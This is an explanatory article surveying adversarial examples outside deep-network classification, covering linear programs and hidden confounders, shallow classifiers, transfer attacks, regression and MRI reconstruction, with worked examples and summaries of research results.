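# Adversarial attacks outside classification: from neural networks to linear programs

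## What are adversarial examples, linear programs and hidden confounders?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model's output wrong or harmful. The best-known cases come from image classification, where a program gives each picture a label such as "panda" or "dog", and a change too small for a person to notice can change the label. Those programs were deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple calculations whose parameters are learned from examples. The weakness therefore seemed specific to deep networks.

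In *Can Linear Programs Have Adversarial Examples?*, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2021) argue that linear programs can also have adversarial examples. A linear program finds the best plan that a set of constraints allows, such as the cheapest route or the best allocation of staff to jobs. Unlike a neural network classifier, it has no layers or learned parameters and assigns no labels. Their argument relies on an idea from the study of cause and effect called a hidden confounder, which is a common cause that a model of the data leaves out.

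### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term, along with a procedure for finding such inputs. They took a correctly classified image x, stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and chose a wrong label l. They then looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f output l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1

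The norm ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Finding the exact minimum is hard for a deep network, so they approximated it. The search succeeded for every network and sample they tried. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich".

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise roughly sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable but left the accuracy at 51%.

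A faster recipe came a year later from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method computes the whole perturbation in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's trained parameters, which the attacker doesn't change. J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. The sign function replaces each of these rates with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The perturbation budget ε is in this case the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel, and η is the resulting perturbation. The attacker feeds the network x + η in place of x.

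The formula follows from a straight-line approximation. Close to x, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times that pixel's change. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, and the loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so many tiny increases can add up to a large one.

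In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, ε is 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and this is enough to change a large photograph classifier's label. On MNIST they used a much larger ε, 0.25, because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. A deep "maxout" network then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

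Szegedy and colleagues choose a wrong output and look for the smallest change to the input that produces it. The fast gradient sign method instead fixes the size of the change and uses it to increase the loss. Both methods need a measure of the change's size and a standard for judging whether the output has become worse. These are easy to find for images, because people can look at a picture and agree on what it shows.

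Later definitions keep this core idea. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a somewhat broader definition. It covers a modified input that induces "misclassification or misbehavior", which can include inputs to models that do not classify. But it refers only to machine learning models, so as worded it excludes linear programs.

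All of these attacks are evasion, meaning that the attacker alters an input to a model that has already been trained. In poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training data or the training process to make the model faulty. For example, a spammer might evade a filter by misspelling suspicious words, or poison it by planting misleading messages in its training data. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker can influence only the test data, as in evasion, or the training data as well, as in poisoning. The comparison with linear programs concerns evasion, because a linear program has no training stage and its data are its input. The distinction is slightly less clear when someone estimates those data from past records, since an attacker might then corrupt the records.

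Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The fast gradient sign method requires the network's parameters to compute the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues call this a white-box attack. They also describe black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker then either estimates the gradient from those outputs or builds the attack on a substitute model and uses it against the target.

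### Linear programs

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear objective over all the points that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2024), in *Structural causal models reveal confounder bias in linear program modelling*, the journal version of their earlier paper, write the solution as

x∗ = argmax ⟨w, x⟩ over all x with Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0

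The vector x holds the quantities to decide. The cost vector w holds one coefficient for each of them, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The name "cost vector" is customary even when the LP maximises. Each row of the matrix A and the matching entry of b define one constraint. The points that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible region, which has flat sides and corners called vertices.

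Suppose a bakery earns 3 on each tray of bread and 2 on each tray of rolls. The oven holds 4 trays, and there is flour for at most 3 trays of bread. If the bakery bakes x₁ trays of bread and x₂ of rolls, the LP maximises 3x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, x₁ ≤ 3 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. The feasible region has vertices at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), where the bakery earns 0, 9, 11 and 8, so it should bake 3 trays of bread and 1 of rolls.

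Checking only the corners is enough here because an LP whose feasible region is bounded and non-empty always has an optimal solution at a corner, though other points may be optimal too. If bread also earned 2 a tray, (3, 1), (0, 4) and every point on the edge between them would tie at 8, and the solver would return one of them.

The solution map is the function that takes an LP's data to the solution that the solver returns. It corresponds to the classifier f for images. Zečević and colleagues also call w a "weight" vector, which can be misleading. A network's weights are part of the model and come from training, whereas the entries of w are prices, distances or scores that somebody supplies, so an attacker who changes them changes the input.

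Two classical problems recur in this literature. In linear assignment, a planner matches workers to an equal number of tasks. The number wᵢⱼ says how well worker i suits task j, and the variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the planner pairs them and 0 if not:

maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every worker i, Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every task j, and 0 ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1

The two sums require every worker to have exactly one task and every task exactly one worker. Suppose one worker scores 5 on the first task and 4 on the second, while another scores 4 and 2. Assigning the first worker to the first task gives a total of 5 + 2 = 7, and swapping the tasks gives 4 + 4 = 8, so the swapped matching is the LP's optimal solution. The constraints allow fractions, such as half a worker on each task, but every vertex of the feasible region consists of zeros and ones. A solver that returns a vertex therefore returns a proper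 matching.

The shortest path problem concerns a network of places joined by one-way links, or edges. Here wᵢⱼ is the length of the edge from i to j (or its toll, or its travel time), and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the route uses that edge. For a journey from s to t the LP is

minimise Σ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ − Σⱼ xⱼᵢ = 1 if i = s, −1 if i = t, and 0 at every other place i, with 0 ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1

The left side is the number of edges on which the route leaves i minus the number on which it enters i. The traveller leaves the start once more than they enter it, enters the destination once more than they leave it, and leaves every other place as often as they enter it. When all lengths are positive, an optimal vertex is a single unbroken route.

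### Structural causal models and hidden confounders

Somebody has to choose the cost vector, often on the basis of data about people or things, and those data have causes. A structural causal model (SCM) is a formal description of such causes, in the tradition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has four parts, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. V is the set of variables that the model describes, and U is the set of outside influences, or noise, that it does not explain. F contains one equation for each variable in V,

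vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ (short for "parents") stands for the values of that variable's direct causes within V, and uᵢ for the outside influences that act on it. P(U) gives the probabilities of the outside influences. Sampling from P(U) and working through the equations generates data.

Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with a vaccination plan. A planner has two numbers for each person, health H and vaccine priority P. Poorer health causes higher priority, so H is a parent of P. Wealth affects both but is missing from the planner's data, so it can appear in the planner's SCM only as an outside influence, U_C, in the equations for both H and P. This makes wealth a hidden confounder, which is an unmodelled common cause of at least two modelled variables. Wealth would still be a confounder, but not a hidden one, if the planner recorded it and gave it its own equation.

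A made-up example shows how this misleads. Let health be h = u_C + u_H and priority be p = −h + 0.5u_C + u_P, where the three influences are independent and u_C and u_H vary equally. One extra point of health, with wealth held fixed, lowers priority by 1. But a planner who fits a straight line to a large sample of h and p will find a slope of about −0.75, because healthier people in this population also tend to be wealthier, and wealth raises their priority. In more extreme cases, a shared cause can make two variables move together when neither affects the other. Zečević and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that a simple regression on the health and priority data reveals a causal relation and leaves only its direction open, since the regression shows only an association.

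A set of modelled variables is causally sufficient if it has no hidden confounders, a definition credited to Peter Spirtes. In this example, health and priority alone are causally insufficient, but adding wealth makes the set sufficient, provided that no other common cause is missing. A causally sufficient model can still leave out important variables. If a person's distance from the clinic affected neither health nor priority, omitting it would not make the model causally insufficient, however much that distance mattered to the people concerned.

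### What "outside classification" can mean

The phrase covers classifiers that are not deep networks, deep networks that do something other than classify, and systems that nobody trained. Evidence about one of these does not settle questions about the other two.

A spam filter that adds up a score for each word in a message is a classifier without depth. If small changes to a message fool it, then a classifier does not need depth to be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues complained in 2014 that people often read the first results as a flaw specific to deep networks. But the spam filter still assigns labels, so its errors are still wrong labels.

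A deep network that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, needs a different standard of error from a classifier. Nearly any change to the input moves the prediction a little, and no boundary between labels marks where it becomes wrong. Anyone who claims an attack has to say how large an error counts and why the change in the input did not justify the new prediction.

Harm is harder to define for a linear program (LP), because an exact solver returns a best solution for whatever data it receives, even altered data, so the output is never wrong by the LP's own objective. The harm has to be measured by another standard, such as the objective computed with the unaltered data or a quantity that the LP leaves out. Zečević and colleagues choose the second. Their "hidden confounder attack" makes a small change to the cost vector that shifts the total of a hidden confounder, such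 as the wealth of the people who get vaccinated. They also hypothesize more broadly that vulnerability comes from the way a problem is specified, not from the model that solves it. Successful attacks on spam filters or demand forecasts could not establish this on their own, because both of those systems learn from data.

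## Do classifiers that are not deep networks have adversarial examples?

A linear classifier is the easiest case, because anyone can work out its worst small change exactly. The classifier multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and chooses a label according to whether the total is positive or negative:

s(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. If the changes are η₁, …, ηₙ, the score moves by θ₁η₁ + … + θₙηₙ. As in the fast gradient sign method, the attacker does best to change every input by the full ε, here with the sign of its weight, which adds ε|θᵢ| per input. The largest possible rise in the score is therefore

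ε(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₙ|)

and the opposite changes lower the score by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues write this as εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. Changing one typical input would move the score by only 0.001. Random changes also achieve little. If every weight has size 0.1 and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the movements cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.03.

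Whether a shift of 1.0 changes the label depends on the starting score. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Shifting a score from 0.5 to −0.5 changes 62% confidence in one label to 62% confidence in the other. But if the score starts at 3, the same shift only lowers the confidence from 95% to 88%.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white (ε = 0.25). For this model, the method finds the exact worst change within that limit. They also argue that linear models are less able to resist adversarial examples than deep ones, because a linear model can't hold its output constant around each training point and still give different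 points different outputs. A network with a hidden layer can at least represent such a function, even if ordinary training doesn't find it.

### Support vector machines

Attacks on shallow classifiers are as old as the term "adversarial example". *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector used the counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Removing a keyword can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a set number. The researchers collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, trained the detectors on half of them, and set each one to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files.

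A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. The attack added the keyword with the most influence on the score, usually /Linearized, and moved on to the next if that keyword's count reached its cap. After 5 to 10 additions, the linear SVM missed almost all the malicious files.

This weakness differs from the one in the derivation above. When the budget limits the total change rather than the change to each input, the largest possible shift in a linear score is the budget times the largest usable weight, regardless of the number of inputs. A few large weights were enough for an attacker to defeat the PDF detector. Since nobody looks at keyword counts, a "small" change here means one that takes the attacker little effort, rather than one that is hard to notice.

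An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its closeness to known examples, resisted the attack somewhat better. A small neural network seemed safer still, but largely because its score was almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no useful direction. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each altered file towards known harmless ones, and many more attacks succeeded. The attacker also did not need to know the detector's details, because attacks designed on a substitute trained on 100 files labelled by the real detector worked nearly as well.

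### How to attack a tree

A decision tree passes an input through a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as "pixel 300 is below 0.4", until it reaches a leaf that carries a label or a number. Tree ensembles combine many trees. A random forest trains its trees separately on random samples of the data, while gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient boosting.

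A decision tree's output is constant within each box of inputs and jumps at the edges. Its gradient is zero inside the boxes and undefined at the jumps, so an attack can't use the gradient to choose a change. But an attacker who has the model can read its thresholds. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, start at the leaf the input reaches, look for a nearby leaf with a different label, and change only the features that appear in the conditions between the two. If a condition requires a feature to be below 0.40 and its value is 0.39, a change of 0.01 may be enough to change the label.

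Ensembles are harder, because a change that helps in one tree may hurt in another. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved that even finding some input with a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but the problem was manageable for ensembles trained on real data. They wrote the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, which is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Some variables record which conditions are true, and others record which leaf is active in each tree. The constraints keep the conditions consistent (an input below 0.3 is also below 0.5), allow exactly one active leaf per tree, and require the ensemble's total to cross zero. The solver then minimises the distance from the original input, which gives the smallest change that switches the label. *Robustness for Non-Parametric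 Classification* (2019) calls the size of this change the robustness radius.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that all seven labelled correctly. They measured the smallest successful change in four ways: the number of changed pixels, the total change, the Euclidean length and the largest change to any pixel. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, as good as any model in the comparison, yet they were the easiest to evade by all four measures. The RBF SVM was the hardest. The comparison slightly favours the RBF SVM and the neural network, because the researchers had only an approximate search for those two, which may have missed smaller changes. But that can't explain why the trees did worse than the linear classifiers, because the researchers found exact answers for both.

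Adding adversarial examples to the training data made the trees harder to fool by only one of four measures. After 1,000 rounds of boosting with attacked digits, an attacker had to change more pixels to fool the trees than to fool any other model tested. But by the other three measures, the hardened trees were easier to fool than the original trees.

These experiments are a decade old and use clean images of digits. Recent work uses tables of security data, where tree ensembles are in everyday use, and one of its main findings is that an unsuitable attack can make these models look robust when they aren't. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, averaged each model's accuracy over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. On a set of phishing web addresses, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.981 without an attack. It averaged 0.980 under an attack called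 ZOO but 0.362 under another called Square Attack. ZOO estimates the gradient by nudging each input and observing the change in the model's loss. A nudge that stays inside a box doesn't change the loss, so the estimate is close to zero and the attack moves more or less at random. Giving ZOO ten times as many iterations did not improve it on this model. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that increase the loss, which works even when the loss changes in steps.

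A small neural network on the same phishing data averaged 0.610 under the fast gradient sign method. XGBoost did worse than the network even though the attacker could only query XGBoost, which fits the older result on digits. The figures come from single runs, and those for trees use only 300 test cases. The changes may also be unrealistic. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as having two or three possible values, so a fractional change to one matches no real web address.

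An attacker can also get around a model's lack of a gradient by training a smooth substitute. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a small neural network to imitate XGBoost's predicted probabilities for network traffic, attacked that network by following its gradient, and fed the altered rows to XGBoost. They did the same to TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two large pretrained networks for tables. In most settings the attack changed more predictions than random noise under the same size limit, a control that older studies often lack. The attack could alter every feature freely, so the results show a weakness in the models but not whether anyone could send such traffic. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also found TabICL and an earlier version of TabPFN easy to evade, but both are deep networks, so only the XGBoost results are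 evidence about shallow models.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier has no learned weights. It stores the training data, finds the k stored points closest to a new input, and returns their most common label. When k = 1, an attacker must move the input by at least (d₂ − d₁)/2 to get it misclassified, where d₁ is the distance from the original input to the nearest stored point with the right label and d₂ is the distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. The classifier is therefore fragile wherever points with different labels lie close together, and a few mislabelled points can cause this.

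Increasing k, the number of neighbours a nearest-neighbour classifier uses, reduces the influence of any single training point. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, found that the classifier may be inherently fragile when k is small. If k grows fast enough with the amount of data, its robustness approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier, which always chooses the label with the highest true probability. They also designed a version with k = 1 that is provably robust given enough data.

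Other theorists are more optimistic about the ordinary version. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) summarises an argument by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell that nearest neighbours are naturally robust under certain assumptions. If the data lie on a thin surface within the space of inputs, the region closest to each stored point extends far out from that surface, in the directions that adversarial examples are thought to exploit. The two results are compatible because both are conditional, and which one applies depends on how well the classes are separated in the data.

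Papernot and colleagues attacked the k = 1 classifier by replacing its hard choice with a weighted vote, in which a stored point's weight falls off smoothly with distance. The smoothed version has a gradient, and input changes that make it misclassify can also make the original misclassify.

### Attacks that transfer between models

An adversarial example transfers when it is made to mislead one model and also misleads another. Papernot and colleagues trained a deep network, a logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same handwritten digits. They made adversarial examples against each model and tried them on the others. Of the digits altered to mislead the logistic regression, the SVM misclassified 91.43% and the tree 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest to mislead, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%, including on examples made against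 the network itself. A majority vote of all five models misclassified up to 44.14% of the altered digits.

The budgets were large, with an ε of 0.25 for the gradient-based attacks, and the comparison has no random-noise control, so some of the tree's errors may have come simply from the amount of change. The attack on the tree also made much smaller changes than the others, so its low transfer rates are not comparable with theirs.

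Adversarial examples also transferred to commercial systems. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the digits to services from Amazon and Google, which trained classifiers by methods unknown to the researchers. With 800 queries, they trained a logistic regression to imitate each service. Examples made against the imitations with an ε of 0.3 misled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Amazon later disclosed in its documentation that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which makes the Amazon result less surprising.

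Adversarial examples don't always transfer from one model to another. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites experiments in which transfer failed between vulnerable models, and notes that the causes of transfer are poorly understood. Transfer also requires two models that do the same task.

### Why do adversarial examples exist?

A classifier does not have to be a deep network to have adversarial examples. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) list several rival explanations for adversarial examples and add their own. The explanations differ in how widely they apply beyond deep networks.

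Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to **linearity in high dimension**. They argue that deep networks behave much like linear models and so inherit the shift of εmn. This explanation directly predicts adversarial examples for logistic regression and linear SVMs. It also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on the same task should learn similar weights. In one test on altered digits, when a deep network and a shallow linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and an RBF network, which responds only near particular points.

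Kantchelian and colleagues point out that boosted trees are extremely nonlinear and yet easier to evade than their neural network. This doesn't refute the claim that linearity is enough to cause adversarial examples, or that it is their main cause in neural networks, but trees must have another cause. The argument from dimension is also incomplete, because the shift grows with the number of inputs only if the weights keep their average size. A photograph with four times as many pixels shows much the same scene, and training might settle on weights a quarter as large, leaving the shift unchanged. Whether the shift changes the classification depends on its size relative to the gap between the classes' scores.

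Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that vulnerability to adversarial examples is a property of the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises their view that data contain patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse, and that models learn these patterns because they help with prediction. This should hold for any model that learns from such data, whatever its structure, and it would explain why attacks transfer between models. In the PDF detector example, the keywords that the attack added occur mainly in harmless files, so a detector is right to use them, but anyone can insert them into a malicious file.

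The data do not seem to be the whole explanation, though. If they were, models with similar accuracy on the same data should be about equally fragile, but the trees and the RBF SVM in the digit comparison differed in fragility, and adversarial examples transferred only weakly to the deep network. The explanation also depends on learning, so it doesn't apply directly to an LP unless a learned model supplies the LP's data.

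In a space with many dimensions, a small set of misclassified inputs can be close to almost all the others. Suppose inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of all inputs lie within about 2.3 of a misclassified one. That distance is about 7% of the length of a typical input, which is about 32. The result holds for every classifier with that error rate, including decision trees and nearest neighbours.

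Real data, however, are not spread out like this. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in one class of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, vary in only about 10 to 20 effective dimensions, although each image consists of 3,072 numbers. In 20 dimensions a typical normally distributed input has length 4.5, so a change of 2.3 is no longer small. The share of test images that networks trained for the same CIFAR-10 task still classify correctly under attack also ranges from 0% to over 70%, so the geometry of the data alone can't explain how vulnerable a network is. The argument doesn't apply to an exact LP solver, because the solver makes no errors by the LP's own objective.

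**Exponential misalignment.** Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the inputs a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence form a region with about 3,060 effective dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of the class have roughly 10. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network assigns exponentially many images to the class that no person would. Because the region extends in nearly every direction, it also passes close to any given image.

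They make this precise for a region shaped like an ellipsoid with d dimensions, in a space of D inputs that each run from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the region's edge is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Each dimension that the region lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region of few dimensions to about 50 for one that has them all. In 18 real networks, the more robust ones did have regions of lower dimension, though even the best were still at about 250.

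All 18 are neural networks, so the evidence doesn't cover other classifiers, though the reasoning might. A linear classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, and that region also extends in every direction, so by the same reasoning it should have adversarial examples too. But the regions of trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers also have full dimension, so dimension in this strict sense can't explain why some classifiers are more fragile than others.

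The measurement method raises another doubt. To sample a region, the researchers start from random noise and adjust it until the network classifies it with high confidence. If the region lies close to almost every input, the search stops near where it began, and the samples are still mostly noise, which varies in all directions. The region's closeness could therefore cause the high measured dimension rather than result from it. The human side of the comparison is also indirect, because it comes from photographs in the data set rather than from asking people which images they would accept as a cat.

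## Do models that predict numbers, rebuild images or choose actions have adversarial examples?

When a model's output is not a label, someone has to decide what counts as a successful attack. For a model that predicts house prices, the attack might have to cause an error larger than a chosen tolerance, such as £20,000. For software that rebuilds a medical scan from incomplete measurements, success might mean producing an artefact, a feature of the image that doesn't exist in the patient. For a program that controls a robot or plays a board game, success means a lower reward or a lost game. The choice of standard sometimes determines which of two models looks more robust.

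### Predicting a number

The prediction ŷ of a linear regression is the same kind of weighted sum as a linear classifier's score. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can therefore move it up or down by as much as ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Let y be the true value and r = ŷ − y the error before the attack. The squared error is largest when the shift has the same sign as r and is as big as possible, so

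worst-case squared error = (|r| + ε‖θ‖₁)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖θ‖₁ + ε²‖θ‖₁²

If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the Euclidean length ‖θ‖₂ replaces ‖θ‖₁ in the formula.

If the largest shift in the prediction is 1.0, as in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, an attacker can turn an error of 0.5 into one of 1.5, raising the squared error from 0.25 to 2.25. If each input instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the squared error rises to only 0.251 on average. Linear regressors therefore have the same weakness as linear classifiers.

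The largest possible shift is the same for every input, so the attacker succeeds on either all inputs or none, depending on the tolerance, which is the shift at which an attack counts as successful. In this example, the attacker always succeeds if the tolerance is 0.9 and never succeeds if it is 1.1. A success rate for a linear regressor therefore means little unless the tolerance has an independent justification, such as the cost of mispricing a house. Even a shift within the tolerance may matter if it changes the decision of an optimiser that uses the prediction.

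A neural network that predicts a number has no fixed weight for each input feature, but close to a given input its gradient acts as a set of weights. The largest shift an attack can cause in the prediction therefore varies from input to input, and the attack's success rate falls gradually as the tolerance rises.

A large shift can also be correct. If a homeowner adds a bedroom, the predicted price should go up. An attack on a price model has to change the model's input without changing what the house is worth. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose house is 4 km from the nearest station but who tells the surveyor that it is closer.

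They aim to train a linear predictor that anticipates such lies. They set this up as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that contains another. In the inner problem, the attacker knows the predictor's weights and alters the features to bring the prediction as close as possible to a target. In the outer problem, the learner chooses the weights that give the lowest squared error on ordinary and altered examples together. In the tests, the attacker's target was the true value plus two standard deviations, so an attack could succeed to different degrees, with no set threshold for success.

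Benfield and colleagues evaluated their predictor on quality scores for 4,898 wines and sale prices for 414 houses, and attacked a tenth of the test examples. The predictor at its best settings had a lower mean squared error than ordinary linear regression. Those settings included only one altered example in training for the wines and two for the houses. With many more altered examples, the error rose back to about that of ordinary regression, because the predictor was trained for more manipulation than the test data contained.

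The experiments require the altered features to have a high cosine similarity to the original ones, but this does little to limit the size of the lies. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, not their lengths, so an owner who multiplies every feature by 1.2 keeps the similarity at its maximum of 1. Since the predictor is a weighted sum with no constant term, the predicted price rises by 20%. If the original prediction was positive, the attacker can reach any positive target by scaling the features. The experiments therefore test coordinated lies of almost any size and provide little evidence about small changes.

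The model is also "pessimistic", meaning that when several lies serve the attacker equally well, the attacker chooses the one that hurts the learner most. With a linear predictor this makes no difference, because all lies that hit the target produce the same prediction and so the same loss. Benfield and colleagues call a feature vulnerable if the attacker changed it only a little, as with the chlorides in wine. But an attacker who wants to move a weighted sum efficiently changes the features with large weights most, so a small change may only mean that the feature hardly affects the prediction.

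Linear regression is open to poisoning as well as evasion. In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) worked out which single extra training point shifts a chosen coefficient the most, given a limit on the point's Euclidean length. Suppose 100 training points lie exactly on the line y = x, with squared x values that add up to 100. Least squares through the origin gives a slope of 1. Adding one point at x = 6, y = −8 reduces the slope to (100 − 48)/(100 + 36), or about 0.38. The added point makes up under 1% of the data, but it is an obvious outlier.

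### Rebuilding an image

A network that turns a scanner's readings into a picture is a regressor with tens of thousands of outputs, one for each pixel. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) does not record pixels directly. The scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how much of the image consists of broad or fine waves of brightness. A full set of measurements takes too long, so hospitals collect only some of them and use software to reconstruct the image. The usual model is

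y = Ax + e

where x is the true image, A describes the scanner, e is noise and y is the list of readings. There are fewer readings than pixels, so many different images fit the same readings, and the software needs some further assumption about what images look like.

Classical methods assume sparsity, which means that a few large coefficients describe most of the image. One of them, ℓ₁-minimisation, looks for the image that minimises

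‖Ax − y‖₂² + λ‖Hx‖₁

Here H converts the image into wavelet coefficients, which describe its detail at different scales, and λ sets how strongly the method favours sparse images. Another classical method, total-variation minimisation, favours images in which few neighbouring pixels differ. Neither method learns weights from examples, although somebody has to tune λ. If trained networks and methods like these are both fragile, training can't be the only cause.

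In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) attacked networks for MRI and for computed tomography, which builds images from X-rays. They searched for a small change r to an image x that made the network's reconstruction from the measurements A(x + r) very different from its reconstruction from Ax. Barely visible changes produced severe artefacts in three MRI networks (Deep MRI, AUTOMAP and MRI-VN), while the tomography network Med 50 was moderately unstable.

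With Deep MRI, the largest change caused the most pixel error, but it ruined the image so badly that a doctor would discard it. The smallest change was invisible and produced an incorrect but believable image, so it might be more likely to lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Antun and colleagues also added playing-card symbols and letters to the images to test whether the networks preserved small details. A network called Ell 50 lost all of them, while Deep MRI kept them despite its extreme sensitivity to tiny changes. Losing a detail is a serious fault in a medical scan, but it is the opposite of an adversarial example, because a visible change to the input does not appear in the output.

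When Antun and colleagues gave classical methods the readings that had misled the networks, the reconstructions were unaffected. They also had a theoretical reason to attribute the errors to deep learning. A classifier's output has to jump from one label to another somewhere, but reconstruction requires no jump, and stable methods exist whose output changes continuously with the readings. They concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable methods for this task.

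But the comparison was unfair to the networks, because the researchers had designed every perturbation to mislead a network. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) made separate attacks for four methods: two trained networks (U-net and VarNet), ℓ₁-minimisation, and ConvDecoder, a network with no advance training that the software fits to each scan's readings, starting from random weights. They used ten knee scans, limited the perturbations to 8% of the readings' total Euclidean length, and applied each perturbation to all four methods.

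An attack on ℓ₁-minimisation needs a workaround because the method's output is the solution to an optimisation problem and has no readily available gradient. Darestani and colleagues adjusted an image and a perturbation of the readings together, keeping the ℓ₁ loss low for the altered readings while pushing the image away from the true one. They then discarded that image, ran ordinary ℓ₁-minimisation on the altered readings, and measured how much the reconstruction had degraded.

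All four methods were vulnerable. Perturbations made for U-net had a fairly mild effect on ℓ₁-minimisation, as in the earlier study, but perturbations made for ℓ₁-minimisation damaged it significantly and had only a mild effect on U-net. This comparison also serves as a control, because it shows that perturbations of the same size do different amounts of damage depending on which method they were made for.

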